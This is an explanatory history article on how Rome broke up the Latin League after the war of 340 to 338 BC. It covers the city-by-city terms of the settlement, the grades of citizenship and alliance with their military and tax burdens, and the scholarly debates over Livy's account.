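# Rome's Latin settlement of 338 BC and the practice of binding allies one by one

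## What bound Rome and the Latin cities together before 338 BC?

In 338 BC the Roman Republic won a three-year war against its nearest neighbours, the Latin cities to its south and east. The Senate then broke up the association through which those cities had acted together and decided each city's future separately. It made some of the defeated full Roman citizens, gave others citizenship without the vote, and kept the rest as allies who could no longer marry, make contracts or hold councils with one another. The settlement looks like an early case of divide and rule, but how well that description fits depends partly on how much the cities had been able to do together before 338.

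The evidence for that earlier period is late. Livy's *Ab urbe condita* (translated in 1912), written some three centuries after the war, gives the only continuous narrative of it. Dionysius of Halicarnassus, a Greek historian of the same generation, adds some documents and episodes. Both relied on earlier Roman historians whose books are lost, and both composed speeches for their characters, as ancient historians normally did. The names of cities and the order of campaigns are probably more reliable than the motives and speeches.

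### What the cities shared

A Latin city was a small self-governing town with its own farmland, citizens and magistrates. The cities had no central government, but they shared the language, customs, myths and cults that made them Latin. Meunier (2025), in *Homo Romanvs natvs in Latio*, stresses that "Latin" was originally the name of a people and "Roman" the name of one citizen body within it. Rome was therefore a Latin city itself, and *Roma y los latinos* starts from this point. Ancient writers, however, mostly used "Latins" to mean the Latins other than the Romans.

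The Latin League is modern historians' name for the association of Latin cities that shared a festival, councils, mutual legal rights and, at times, an army. The name implies a more orderly organization than the evidence supports. Tradition gave the league thirty members, but one ancient list of them is alphabetical, which suggests that it was compiled late. An incomplete inscription recorded by the Roman statesman Cato the Elder names only eight communities, among them Tusculum, Aricia, Lanuvium and Tibur.

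Every spring the cities held the Latin Festival on the Alban Mount, southeast of Rome. WordDisk's *Feriae Latinae* describes a truce that lasted throughout the festival, with each city sending a representative and offerings such as sheep and cheese. The peoples sacrificed together to Jupiter Latiaris, the Jupiter of the Latins. Rome's two consuls, who headed the state and commanded its armies for a year, had to complete the rite before they left on campaign. Meunier cites the historian Christopher Smith's view that the whole festival was about preparing for war.

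The cities also met in council near a grove and spring of Ferentina. Livy describes a muster there in the time of the Roman kings, when young men from all thirty towns assembled under arms. In his account, King Tarquin combined one Latin and one Roman century (a company of infantry) in each larger unit, so that the Latins would have no general, separate command or standards of their own. The episode may be legend, but it at least shows that a Roman historian found it natural to credit an early king with this precaution. Key to Umbria's *Roman Republic*, an online history, sets out another story from Livy, in which King Servius Tullius persuaded the Latin leaders to help build a temple of Diana at Rome. Livy took their agreement as an admission that Rome led them.

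Private law probably mattered more from day to day. The right of intermarriage (conubium) allowed members of different communities to contract a marriage recognised by the law of both. The right of contract (commercium) allowed them to buy and own property and enforce contracts under each other's law. A Latin could also become a citizen of another Latin city by moving there, which modern scholars call the right of migration.

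Meunier thinks these rights suited the leading families especially, because they could marry, hold land and pursue careers across city boundaries. The Plautii came from the country southeast of Rome, had a branch in Rome before 358 BC, and supplied a consul that year. The Manlii, an old Roman family, had possessions at Tusculum. During the war, the son of the consul Manlius rode up to an enemy outpost, and the Tusculan officer in charge recognised him. Livy explains that this was because the prominent men on both sides all knew one another.

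### The treaty of 493 BC

A treaty (foedus) was a sworn agreement between Rome and another community. The one that governed Rome's dealings with the Latins traditionally dates from 493 BC, and it carries the name of Spurius Cassius, a consul of that year. Livy reports little more than that Rome made a treaty with the Latin towns and that one consul stayed behind in the city to see to it. Dionysius gives the terms:

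- Peace was to last between the Romans and all the Latin cities for as long as heaven and earth kept their places.
- Neither side was to make war on the other, bring in foreign enemies, or give safe passage to anyone attacking the other.
- Each was to help the other with all its forces when an enemy attacked.
- Each was to have an equal share of the plunder from their common wars.
- Courts were to decide lawsuits over private contracts within ten days, in the community where the parties had made the contract.
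- Nobody was to add to the treaty or take anything away from it without the consent of the Romans and of all the Latins.

Dionysius wrote nearly five centuries later, but a bronze copy of the treaty stood in the Forum, Rome's central square, until the time of the orator Cicero, a generation before him. His version may therefore go back to a real text, though it may be incomplete. According to *Treaties, allies and the Roman conquest of Italy* (2009), this was an alliance on equal terms if his terms are accurate, but in practice the Romans increasingly dominated it.

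"Equal" here meant that Rome counted for as much as all the other cities combined. But the last clause gave the Latins some protection. Any change required the agreement of all the cities, so on paper Rome could not revise the bargain with Tibur or Lanuvium alone.

Dionysius does not say who was to command the joint army. The main evidence is a fragment of the antiquarian Lucius Cincius, which Festus copied into his Latin dictionary. Cincius says that the Latins used to deliberate about the command at the spring of Ferentina, and describes what happened in a year when it fell to the Romans to send a general "by order of the Latin name". Many modern historians have taken this to mean that Rome and the Latin cities took turns commanding, and that later Roman writers exaggerated how early Rome was in charge.

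Sánchez (2014), in *Le fragment de L. Cincius (Festus p. 276 L) et le commandement*, rejects that reading after a close analysis of the vocabulary and grammar. He argues that Rome never belonged to the League and that a Roman always led when the two sides fought together under the treaty. The general took the auspices (looked for signs of divine approval) on the Capitol, Rome's citadel hill, and the Latin troops then greeted him at the city gate as praetor, or commander. One possible compromise is that the Latins sent for a Roman general only in years when there was a campaign to fight.

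*The Tribunes and the Federal Army of the Latin League* (2014) instead treats the early Roman tribunes as commanders of a federal Latin army, partly because the figures for the early "Roman" army look too large for Rome alone. A few damaged sentences are reasonable evidence that the Latins had a meeting place of their own where they discussed military command as a group, but they cannot settle whether the tribunes commanded a federal army.

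### How the balance tipped

In the fifth century Rome and the Latin cities needed each other's troops in a joint army to defend Latium against raids by the Aequi and the Volsci, peoples from the surrounding hills. By the early fourth century that threat had faded, and Rome was outgrowing its neighbours. It captured Veii, its closest Etruscan rival, in 396 BC by the traditional date, and then pushed south into the Pomptine plain. Mommsen, in his nineteenth-century *History of Rome*, held that after these conquests Rome felt strong enough to turn its leadership of the Latins into outright subjection. He pointed to a commercial treaty of about 348 BC between Rome and Carthage, the North African sea power. Carthage promised not to harm the Latin towns subject to Rome (Ardea, Antium, Circeii and Tarracina), but the promise did not protect a town that broke away from the Roman alliance.

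About 381 BC Rome absorbed the Latin city of Tusculum into its citizen body. Italians would fight for Roman citizenship three centuries later, but Tusculum's neighbours probably saw this as an annexation. The historian Michel Humbert, whom Meunier quotes, argued that the Latins went to war in 340 because they wanted to share power with Rome rather than be absorbed as Tusculum had been. Meunier replies that Humbert credits all the Latins with one feeling when cities and families were divided, and Tusculum itself is an awkward case, since Livy has Tusculan cavalry fighting on the Latin side. The other wars of these years were mostly between Rome and individual cities. *Roman Latin wars* recounts one campaign in which a Roman dictator (an emergency commander) took eight towns subject to Praeneste, stormed Velitrae, and then received Praeneste's surrender.

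In 358 BC some of the Latins renewed their old treaty with Rome, apparently because they feared another Gallic invasion. Tibur and Praeneste, the strongest of Rome's Latin opponents, did not join them and made peace only in 354. The Latins who renewed the treaty had to supply soldiers again. Stephen Oakley, who wrote the standard commentary on these books of Livy, suggests that Latin troops may help explain Rome's expansion in the 350s and 340s (quoted in Key to Umbria). If so, the Latins were helping Rome grow stronger as it surrounded them.

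The Latin cities may also have lost their say over who commanded the joint army. Meunier notes that when the Romans opened the consulship to plebeians (citizens outside the old patrician nobility) in 367 BC, they marked the occasion by adding a day to the Latin Festival. He conjectures that from then on only the consuls commanded the joint army, but this is wrong if Sánchez is right that Romans had always commanded it.

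Livy reports that in 349 the Latins refused to send their troops. In 343 Rome went to war with the Samnites, a powerful league of the southern Apennines, over Campania, the rich country around Capua. Two years later Rome and the Samnites renewed an earlier treaty, which left the peoples living between them exposed. Key to Umbria treats the war that followed as a direct result of that renewal. The members of the coalition against Rome, the Latins, Campanians, Volsci, Sidicini and Aurunci, do seem to have been the peoples with most to fear from the renewed treaty.

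### The demand of 340 BC

In Livy's account of the outbreak, the Romans knew that a revolt was coming and summoned ten leading Latins to Rome, on the pretext of concern for the Samnites. The Latins had two chief magistrates that year, Lucius Annius of Setia and Lucius Numisius of Circeii. Both came from Latin colonies, which were self-governing towns founded by Rome whose settlers held Latin rights, not Roman citizenship. Before the envoys left, Annius told the Latin council that their army doubled Rome's strength, and Livy has him ask, "Those who possess half the strength, do they possess half the government?"

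In Rome he demanded that one consul and half the Senate be Latin, and that the two peoples form a single republic, with its seat at Rome and all its citizens called Romans. The consul Titus Manlius answered that if the Senate agreed, he would enter the chamber with a drawn sword and kill every Latin he found there.

Historians have good reason to distrust Livy's account of Annius demanding one consulship and half the Senate for the Latins in 340 BC. Several of the writers Livy used had lived through the Social War of 91 to 88 BC, when Rome's Italian allies rebelled after Rome refused them citizenship, and Annius sounds very much like a spokesman for those allies. By then a share in the Roman state was highly desirable. In 340 Rome was still a regional power, and many modern scholars think its neighbours were fighting to stay independent of it. Livy himself knew of a report that Capua had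 made the same demand in 216 BC, and rejected it as a copy of this one. The ancient summary of his eighth book, which *Livy, Periochae 6-10* translates, mentions the demand for a consul but not for half the Senate.

The theory that the Latin demand for a consul and half the Senate was projected back from the Social War also has a gap, since no surviving ancient text records the Italians of 91 BC making that demand. Meunier finds an even split between Romans and Latins incredible as stated, but he accepts its core, a demand that Rome share power within the League more fairly. He even counts the resemblance to the Social War as evidence for it. This seems weak, because later writers could so easily have introduced the resemblance that it reveals little about what anyone asked for in 340. It is safest to treat the speech as a Roman reconstruction of the quarrel, with a possible but unprovable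 basis in Latin complaints about supplying soldiers and having no say.

### The war of 340 to 338 BC

In 340 the consuls Manlius and Publius Decius Mus marched into Campania and beat the Latins and their allies near Mount Vesuvius. Livy and Dionysius disagree about the route and about whether the Samnites gave any real help. Lanuvium deliberated for so long that its troops were only just leaving when news of the defeat arrived, and they turned back. Livy relates that their commander remarked that Rome would punish them heavily for so short a march. Numisius raised a second army from the survivors and new recruits, and Manlius defeated it at Trifanum. Rome then confiscated land from the Latins and Campanians and shared it among its poorer citizens. The Campanians, Sidicini and Aurunci left the war. The Latins, angry about the land, fought on in 339 and lost another battle, but the city of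 Pedum held out with help from Tibur, Praeneste, Velitrae, Lanuvium and Antium, and the consul Aemilius went home without taking it.

By 338 the Latins were too weak to campaign but still too bitter to make peace. According to Livy, they agreed that each people would stay inside its own walls and that all Latium would send help to any town the Romans attacked. But the helpers had to set out from different places and could be caught on the way. When the Romans moved on Pedum, only the forces of Tibur and Praeneste, the nearest cities, got there. The consul Gaius Maenius surprised and routed the men of Aricia, Lanuvium and Velitrae at the river Astura as they were joining the Volsci of Antium. It is unclear why they were there, since the Astura lies well to the south, away from Pedum; Key to Umbria suggests that Roman troops had most likely blocked the way north. The other consul, Lucius Furius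 Camillus, beat the Tiburtines outside Pedum, drove back a sally by the townsmen and took the town the same day. The official Roman list of triumphs supports this outline, recording one for Camillus over Pedum and Tibur and one for Maenius over Antium, Velitrae and a third people, probably the Lanuvians. After these victories, the consuls went from city to city, storming some and accepting the surrender of others, and left garrisons.

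Surrender (deditio) was a community's unconditional handing over of itself to Rome, after which Rome set the terms. The terms of 338 drew on a handful of other legal ideas:

- Full citizenship was Roman citizenship with the vote and the right to stand for office, together with tax and army service.
- Citizenship without the vote (civitas sine suffragio) gave a person the private rights and the burdens of a Roman citizen but no vote or office at Rome.
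- A municipium was a town absorbed into the Roman citizen body that kept some local self-government.
- An ally (socius) was a self-governing Italian community that supplied troops to Rome.
- Tributum was the property levy on Roman citizens that paid the soldiers.

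## What did Rome decide for each city after the war?

Before Rome elected the next year's consuls, Lucius Furius Camillus, who had taken Pedum, asked the Senate what should become of Latium. In Livy's version of the speech, Camillus reminded the senators that Rome now held every Latin town. But the Latins kept going back to war, and the Senate needed a way to keep them at peace for good. The senators could be cruel, he said, and wipe out the Latins, leaving empty a country that had supplied Rome with a fine allied army in many great wars. Or they could be kind, follow their ancestors' example, and make Rome greater by giving its citizenship to the people it had beaten.

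Camillus did not formally recommend either punishment or kindness, though he remarked that the firmest empire is one whose subjects are glad to obey. He urged the Senate to act quickly, while whole peoples were still waiting between hope and fear, unable to think.

Livy probably wrote most of Camillus's speech himself, and Machiavelli later drew a political lesson from it. The Senate's reply mattered more to the cities. Camillus had asked a single question about all the Latins, whether there should be a Latium at all. The leading senators praised how he had introduced the subject but declined to answer the question in that form. They said the cities' circumstances differed, so the Senate should judge each case on its merits, and they asked him to raise each city separately by name.

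Under the treaty of 493 BC, the terms could be changed only with the consent of Rome and all the Latins. In 338 the Senate decided alone, and Livy mentions no Latin envoys at the debate. According to Cornell's history of early Rome, *Los Orígenes de Roma*, the settlement followed two principles. Rome dealt with each defeated community individually rather than in groups, and it sorted the communities into formal legal categories, each with its own rights and duties.

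### The terms, city by city

The decisions appear below roughly in the order in which Livy reports them. The second column draws on his account of the campaigns.

| City | Conduct in the war | Terms | Livy's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lanuvium | Helped Pedum in 339; fought at the Astura in 338 | Full citizenship; recovered its sacred things, but had to share the temple and grove of Juno Sospita with the Roman people | None given |
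| Aricia | Fought at the Astura | Full citizenship, on the same terms as Lanuvium | None given |
| Nomentum | No recorded part | Full citizenship, on the same terms as Lanuvium | None given |
| Pedum | Held out in 339; Camillus stormed it in 338 | Full citizenship, on the same terms as Lanuvium | None given |
| Tusculum | Tusculan cavalry fought on the Latin side | Kept the citizenship it already had | A few individuals were to blame, not the community |
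| Velitrae | Helped Pedum in 339; fought at the Astura | Lost its walls; its senators went into exile across the Tiber and Roman colonists took their land | Its people had long been Roman citizens and had revolted many times |
| Antium | Helped Pedum in 339; fought at the Astura | Citizenship; a Roman colony, which its people could join; lost its warships and could own no more | None given |
| Tibur and Praeneste | Sent troops to Pedum in 339 and 338 | Lost land; stayed outside the Roman citizen body | They had once fought beside the Gauls, and had joined the revolt |
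| The remaining Latins | Livy does not name them | Lost intermarriage, contract and common councils with one another | None given |
| Capua | Fought beside the Latins in 340, without its aristocracy | Citizenship without the vote | A reward for the aristocracy's refusal to join the Latins |
| Fundi and Formiae | No recorded part | Citizenship without the vote | They had always allowed free passage through their territory |
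| Cumae and Suessula | No recorded part | The same rights as Capua | None given |

Velitrae received the harshest terms. Any of its exiled senators caught on the Roman side of the Tiber owed a fine of 1,000 asses (a bronze unit of money), and the captor was to hold him until he paid. So many colonists arrived that the town soon looked as full as before. At Antium the Romans took some of the warships into their own docks and burned the others. They fixed the ships' bronze beaks, or *rostra*, to a platform in the Forum, which became known as the Rostra.

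According to Livy, Rome took land from Tibur and Praeneste both for their part in the recent revolt and for their old alliance with the Gauls. The 1912 translation gives only the alliance as the reason, saying that the cities lost land "not owing to" their part in the war. But the Latin text has "not only", and Key to Umbria's *Political Settlements in 340 BC*, which covers the years down to 328, translates it that way. The alliance apparently belonged to the wars that ended in the peace of 354 BC, so the Senate was using a quarrel some twenty years old to justify taking land from these two cities in particular.

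### Same side, different terms

Livy's reasons look fair enough one at a time. They look less convincing when one compares cities that had done much the same thing.

Pedum, Tibur and Praeneste fought in the same place during the same campaign. Camillus had to storm Pedum, yet its people became full citizens and Livy records no penalty. Tibur and Praeneste, which had come to Pedum's rescue, lost territory and remained separate states. The historian Edward Salmon, quoted in Key to Umbria, explained that these proud, ancient and populous towns would have hated annexation, and that absorbing them by force would have kept them permanently on the edge of revolt. They were also too strong to ignore, so Rome made them allies and weakened them. Lily Ross Taylor, who mapped Rome's voting districts, noted that the confiscated land adjoined the territories of two old Roman districts. Key to Umbria adds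 that Tibur and Praeneste needed this land for their defence.

Lanuvium, Aricia, Velitrae and Antium were all on the losing side at the Astura. Lanuvium and Aricia received full citizenship and no recorded penalty apart from a shared temple. Velitrae lost its walls and its ruling class, and Antium lost its fleet. Antium's ships plausibly explain its treatment. Edward Bispham, a historian of Roman Italy quoted in Key to Umbria's *Citizen Settlement in Volscian and Hernician Territory*, points out that it was the only city in the settlement to receive a colony of Roman citizens. Ancient writers associated Antium with piracy from an early date, and Bispham thinks the colony may have been meant partly to stop piracy, though he doubts this was the whole reason.

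Velitrae's punishment is harder to explain. Livy says its people were Roman citizens who kept rebelling, but the Tusculans were also Roman citizens and had also rebelled. They had joined a rising against Rome before their annexation about 381 BC, and some of them fought Rome again in 340. The Senate blamed a few men at Tusculum (Cornell says Rome executed the ringleaders) and left the community alone, but it banished Velitrae's whole town council. Perhaps Velitrae had revolted much more often, as Livy believed. Or the Tusculans may have had better friends in the Senate after four decades as citizens, though no ancient writer reports this.

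Livy's account of the settlement does not mention Setia or Circeii, the home towns of the two Latins who led the revolt in 340. Both appear in his list of thirty colonies from 209 BC, together with Ardea, Norba and Signia. Key to Umbria infers that these five had kept their Latin status in 338 and were among "the rest" of the Latins, who lost their rights with one another. If so, Rome treated the leaders' towns more mildly than Velitrae, or at least Livy knew of no harsher treatment.

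Conduct in the war therefore explains only part of the pattern. Key to Umbria suggests that distance explains much of the rest. The communities that received the vote between 389 and 329 BC all lay within about 60 kilometres of Rome, close enough for their citizens to attend an assembly. Those that received citizenship without the vote in these years lay 90 kilometres away or more, with Velitrae as a possible exception. Distance explains the choice between the two kinds of citizenship well, but it cannot explain why Tibur and Praeneste, which were nearer to Rome than Antium was, received neither. Salmon's point about their strength still seems necessary to explain that.

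Oakley thinks that citizenship was usually a punishment when Rome gave it to a whole community, although Livy presents it as something a city would welcome. The list of recipients supports Oakley. Livy names seven communities in the fighting at Pedum and the Astura, and Rome absorbed all of them except Tibur and Praeneste, which it probably could not absorb safely. The Laurentes, the people of Lavinium on the coast, had stayed out of the war, and they kept their land and their separate existence. If citizenship had been a reward, Rome would presumably have offered it to them first.

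### Two uncertain cases

Livy usually distinguishes full citizenship from citizenship without the vote, but he never states which kind the people of Velitrae had after 338, calling them only Roman citizens "from old times". Heikki Solin, a specialist in Latin inscriptions, thinks they had no vote, possibly until the Social War. His main evidence is a third-century BC bronze tablet from Velitrae, which is not in Latin and names a pair of *meddices*, the magistrates of Oscan-speaking and related peoples. He asks why a town of full Roman citizens would still have been writing official documents in another language and keeping its old offices almost a century later.

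Oakley and Cornell both favour full citizenship. Oakley points out that Livy discusses Velitrae between cities that received the vote, and he doubts that a town so close to Latin-speaking neighbours spoke no Latin. Cornell objects to the assumption that Rome kept full rights for Latins and gave Volscians something less, because he thinks this division by race and language comes from modern scholars, not Roman policy. He also reports Michael Crawford's suggestion that the tablet may have reached Velitrae as plunder, perhaps from Umbria, in which case it would not be evidence of how the town governed itself. Full citizenship seems somewhat more likely, but the case for it rests mostly on the order of Livy's sentences.

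At Antium, the status of the people who chose not to join the colony is uncertain. Livy writes simply that the Antiates received citizenship. Bispham suggests that those outside the colony had no vote, while Oakley thinks the colony at first supervised them. The town may therefore have contained two grades of Roman citizen, at least for a while.

### What Rome had already done in 340

The Senate had already worked this way in 340, when Rome made a smaller settlement after the battle at Trifanum. In Livy's account, that settlement separated the loyal from the disloyal.

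The land that Rome confiscated that year included part of Privernum's territory and the Falernian district north of the river Volturnus, which Capua lost. Livy gives the size of the Roman settlers' plots in iugera (one iugerum was about a quarter of a hectare), but his sentence is awkward and has been read in two ways. In the 1912 translation, each settler in Latium got two iugera there and another three-quarters of a iugerum at Privernum to make up the allotment. Saskia Roselaar, who has catalogued Rome's public land, takes Livy to mean that settlers at Privernum got two and three-quarter iugera and those in Latium only two. Plots in the Falernian district were three iugera, and Livy explains that the extra quarter of a iugerum made up for the distance. On either reading, the largest plots were about three-quarters of a hectare.

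The Laurentes lost nothing because, according to Livy, they had not revolted. Rome renewed its treaty with them, and did so again every year, ten days after the Latin Festival. An inscription from Pompeii names an official who was still responsible for the ceremony in the first century AD. The Laurentes may have meant to fight, though. Key to Umbria follows a text of Livy in which the army that set out too late in 340, and turned back at its own gates, was theirs and not Lanuvium's. If so, Rome overlooked their decision to fight. Key to Umbria suggests a religious motive, since in Roman legend Aeneas, the Trojan ancestor of the Romans, landed on this stretch of coast.

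At Capua, Rome treated the aristocrats who served as cavalry better than the rest of the community. These 1,600 horsemen (*equites*) had refused to join the Latins. Rome exempted them from the confiscations, made them Roman citizens and recorded this on a bronze tablet in the temple of Castor at Rome. It also ordered the people of Campania to pay each of them 450 denarii a year, or 720,000 in total. Rome did not mint the denarius until more than a century later, so the sum is at best a later writer's conversion, but it is clear enough that the defeated Campanians had to pay those who had stayed out of the war.

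Historians disagree about how much the horsemen's citizenship was worth. Oakley thinks it almost certainly included the vote for anyone who was in Rome at election time, while Cornell calls it honorary. Either way, citizenship could be a real reward when Rome gave it to chosen individuals along with an income. The other Campanians later received citizenship without the vote, and Livy describes that too as a compliment to the horsemen. But people who had lost the Falernian land and now had to pay the horsemen every year are unlikely to have seen it that way.

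### One debate or several years?

Livy puts all the decisions of 338 into one meeting. Oakley accepts most of the details but doubts that Rome could have made so many changes within a year. His doubt is supported by Velleius Paterculus, who wrote a short Roman history under the emperor Tiberius and spreads the grants over several years. Velleius dates the grant to the Campanians to 334 BC, the year Rome founded a colony at Cales, on the edge of the Falernian land. In his account, Fundi and Formiae followed three years later, and Acerrae, another Campanian town, a year after that.

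These intervals cannot all be right. Counted from 334, they put Acerrae's grant in 330, but Velleius attributes that grant to the censors (the magistrates who registered citizens and their property) who held office in 332. Livy also dates Acerrae's citizenship without the vote to 332, through a law that the praetor Lucius Papirius proposed. Oakley proposes keeping 334 for Capua and 332 for Acerrae and moving Fundi and Formiae to 329, when Rome also absorbed Privernum after a revolt.

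Oakley argues against dismissing Velleius, even though Velleius contradicts himself. A historian who wanted a tidy chapter could easily have combined several years of decisions into one debate, but it is hard to see why anyone would have scattered a single set of decrees over several years. This is a good argument, especially for Campania. On this dating, about six years passed between Capua's surrender and its final terms, and Oakley supposes that the two sides negotiated in the meantime, with Rome in a much stronger position. Key to Umbria adds that Rome may have wanted its colony at Cales, with 2,500 settlers, in place before it settled the terms.

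The later date also weakens Livy's explanation for Fundi. He reports that its people had earned their citizenship by giving the Romans safe passage, and that in 330 they protested their loyalty when a man from Fundi led the revolt at Privernum. But he knew of an earlier account by the historian Claudius Quadrigarius, in which the consul sent 350 conspirators from Fundi to Rome in chains. If Quadrigarius was right and the grant came in 329, Fundi received citizenship as a defeated town, and the safe-passage story may be a polite invention.

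Even the Latins with full citizenship could not vote until the censors enrolled them in a tribe, which by this time was a territorial voting district. In 332 the censors held the first census after the war and created two new tribes, the Maecia and the Scaptia. Lanuvium almost certainly went into the Maecia, while Aricia joined an existing tribe, the Horatia. According to Key to Umbria, this census largely served to make the settlement in Latium official.

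Rome reused some of the terms in 329, when Privernum surrendered. The Senate sent the town's councillors across the Tiber under the same restrictions as those of Velitrae. The consul Gaius Plautius then argued against punishing anyone else there, because the town lay next to the Samnites and Rome's peace with them was shaky. The Senate agreed to offer the townspeople citizenship, which Oakley takes to have been the kind without the vote. Privernum's usefulness in the next war openly affected its terms.

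### Land, people and the missing treaties

The Danish historian Adam Afzelius estimated how large Rome had become by the end of the process. Cornell reports his figures:

| After the Latin War | Area | Free population |
|---|---|---|
| Territory of Roman citizens of every kind | 5,525 km² | 347,300 |
| Rome and its allies together | 8,505 km² | 484,000 |

By subtraction, the allies held about 2,980 square kilometres and had 136,700 free inhabitants. Nearly three-quarters of the free people under Roman leadership were now citizens of some kind, counting the Campanians, who could not vote. These figures are modern estimates, and their last few digits are unreliable. Cornell's comparison based on them is more robust. Rome and its allies still had less land than the Samnite league, but largely because of Campania, they had the best farmland in peninsular Italy and at least as many people to draw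 on for soldiers.

The allies' place in this system depended on obligations that Livy's chapter on the settlement leaves out. He lists grants of citizenship, confiscations and bans, but mentions no new treaty with Tibur, Praeneste or any other Latin city. He also does not say that the treaty of 493 was cancelled. The only Latin treaty he mentions in the whole settlement is the renewed one with the Laurentes.

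Modern accounts nevertheless describe a set of separate treaties. Oakley writes that individual treaties joined the remaining Latins directly to Rome, and Monica Chiabà, a historian of the early Latin colonies, thinks that the old colony of Cora had one. They are probably right. The Latins kept sending troops, and at Sentinum in 295 BC the allies and Latins outnumbered the Romans, which is hard to imagine without some agreed obligation. With the common councils gone, Rome would have had to make any such agreement with each city separately. But this is an inference from how Rome and the Latins behaved later, and the number and terms of these treaties are unknown.

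## What did each legal status give a community, and what did it cost?

Livy lists which city received which status, but he never explains what a man from Aricia or Capua could now do, or what he owed. Historians work this out from sources written after the settlement: the Greek historian Polybius, who described the Roman army in the second century BC, a few laws and speeches, and the notes of Roman antiquarians. These sources cover what the communities owed more fully than what they gained.

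### Soldiers and money

James Tan sets out these duties in a chapter of Armstrong and Fronda's *Romans at War* (2020), starting with how Rome raised an army from its own citizens. Magistrates drafted some of the men who owned property, and those who stayed at home paid tributum, a tax that funded the soldiers' wages. Tan dates both the wages and the tax to about 406 BC. Some scholars doubt so early a date because Rome did not yet have coins, but under the Twelve Tables, an early Roman law code, people could already pay fines and debts in bronze.

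The table gives Tan's view of what each group contributed. The last column comes from his discussion.

| Status | Soldiers | Money for Rome | Who paid the soldiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full citizens | The draft, into the legions | Tributum | Rome, from the tributum |
| Citizens without the vote | A required contingent in the legions (conjecture) | Tributum or something like it (conjecture) | Rome |
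| Latins | A required contingent in the allied units | None | Their own community, if anyone |
| Other allies | A required contingent in the allied units | None | Their own community, if anyone |

Tan puts question marks beside both entries for citizens without the vote. The other entries are firmer, but they also rely on later evidence. Tan applies Polybius's description of the draft to the fourth century because he thinks it is the best model available, though Polybius wrote almost two centuries after the settlement. A schedule called the *formula togatorum* later governed how many men each ally had to send, but it is uncertain whether Rome already used it in the 330s.

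Allies paid no Roman tax, but Tan thinks Rome could probably call up a larger share of their men than of its own citizens. Rome had to leave enough citizens at home to pay the tributum, and it had no such reason to limit recruitment in allied towns. *A Troubled Beginning* (Helm 2017) notes that Rome brought its defeated enemies into the army in numbers equal to its own troops.

### Full citizens

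Coşkun explains in *Civitas Romana and the inclusion of strangers in the Roman Republic* that Rome usually gave new citizens equality in private law but limited their political rights in various ways. By the second century BC, only citizenship guaranteed the right to appeal against punishments such as flogging.

The new full citizens of 338 also had political rights, but they had to go to Rome to use them. A farmer in Lanuvium would have lost at least a day's work to vote. Tan thinks such rights were worth very little in the fourth century to people who lived far from Rome.

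The town survived as a municipium, but it no longer had its own army. The draft spread its men among other Romans. Ancient accounts of later battles identify Campanian and allied units by their place of origin, and Tan points out that these accounts never identify full citizens this way.

Tributum, a tax, was probably the heaviest cost of citizenship. In 378 BC the Romans refused to fight until they were promised a year without tributum or lawsuits for debt. Livy describes 347 as a happy year partly because there was neither a tax nor a draft. By 311 Rome had doubled its legions from two to four and had twice as many soldiers to pay, so the people it made citizens in 338 had joined shortly before the cost of the army rose.

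Full citizenship did not always carry these burdens. The Roman colonists at Antium and other coastal forts were exempt from the draft because they had to stay and guard the coast. They each received only two iugera of land, about half a hectare, so they cannot have owed much tax either.

### Citizens without the vote

The people of Capua, Cumae and Fundi belonged to no Roman tribe. Mommsen thought that, apart from voting and holding office, they had the same rights and duties as full citizens.

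These communities governed themselves to varying degrees. In Mommsen's account, Capua was one of the better-placed ones, since it kept its own administration and language. Rome sent out prefects to judge cases on behalf of the praetor. According to the dictionary writer Festus, quoted in Key to Umbria's *Citizen Settlement in Campania*, the Roman people elected four prefects for a group of ten places that included Capua, Cumae, Acerrae and Suessula, while the praetor chose the prefects for other towns each year. Festus does not show that prefects were already working in the 330s, but where they did operate, a local man might have to argue his lawsuit before a judge his town had not chosen.

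The evidence about their army service seems contradictory at first. Festus's dictionary records that men from Cumae, Acerrae and Atella served in the legions from the start, but Dionysius lists the Campanians as a separate group at the battle of Asculum, which Rome fought against King Pyrrhus of Epirus in 279 BC. Tan reconciles the two accounts by suggesting that these men fought in their own contingents but drew pay as citizens. This seems likely, because the draft worked through the tribes and could not have reached them.

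The case that they paid tax is weaker. Tan argues that the Romans would hardly have taxed themselves more heavily to pay soldiers from wealthy Campania while asking the Campanians for nothing. He also cites Pseudo-Asconius, an ancient commentator on Cicero, who describes a man struck off the voting rolls as a citizen only in that he paid tributum. The passage shows that a man could owe tax without having a vote, but it concerns a single disgraced Roman. Tan cites no record of a payment from Capua. When the Capuans later made terms with Hannibal, they insisted that he could not conscript them but apparently did not mention money, which counts slightly against Tan's view. Tan replies that they may have been willing to help pay for Hannibal's war, or that Hannibal may never have asked.

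Even the private rights were not entirely secure. Livy reports that about 188 BC the Campanians asked Rome for permission to marry Roman women and to have their existing marriages and children recognised, and Rome agreed. Rome had earlier punished Capua for joining Hannibal, so the Campanians had perhaps lost the right of intermarriage and were asking for it back.

### Latins and the new colonies

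According to Tan, almost all the communities with Latin rights after 338 were Latin colonies. Rome could now give Latin status to any town it founded, and could turn its own citizens into Latins by sending them there.

Cales, in northern Campania, was the first Latin colony founded after the settlement. Its people, the Ausonians, had joined their neighbours the Sidicini in a war against Rome. Livy says that a Roman prisoner escaped over the wall during a festival and told the consul Marcus Valerius Corvus that the townsmen were drunk. Corvus attacked while they slept, took the town and left a garrison. The next year, 334 BC, the new consuls proposed a colony there because, according to Livy, they wanted to do the common people a kindness before the people asked for it. The Senate authorised 2,500 settlers and appointed three commissioners to lead them out and divide up the land.

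A Roman who enrolled as a colonist at Cales received a farm but gave up his Roman citizenship. He became a citizen of Cales, which chose its own magistrates and ran its own affairs. He could probably still marry a Roman and own property under Roman law, and if he moved back to Rome he could become a citizen there again. He no longer owed Rome tributum, but he had to serve in the contingent that Cales sent to the Roman army, and Cales had to pay any wages its soldiers received.

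Emigration to the colonies suited the Roman treasury because Rome no longer had to pay the emigrants when they served as soldiers, while the land they left behind stayed on the tax register under its next owner. Rome used the arrangement repeatedly. Livy reports that in 303 BC it settled 6,000 colonists at Alba, in the country of the Aequi, and 4,000 at Sora. Cornell, whom Tan cites, puts the total for 334 to 263 BC at around 70,000 colonists, many of whom were probably Romans.

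Colonists may have owed Rome mainly army service in return for their land. Tan suggests that Rome took a larger share of men from the colonies than from its own citizens. He admits that this is speculative, but it would help explain why some of the colonies were the first to tell Rome, in 209 BC, that they had no more men or money to give.

### Allies

An ordinary ally kept its own laws, courts, magistrates and taxes. Its people had no vote at Rome and fewer private rights there than Latins did. According to Tan, these rights were the only real difference between Latins and other allies, since both contributed men in the same way and neither paid Roman tax.

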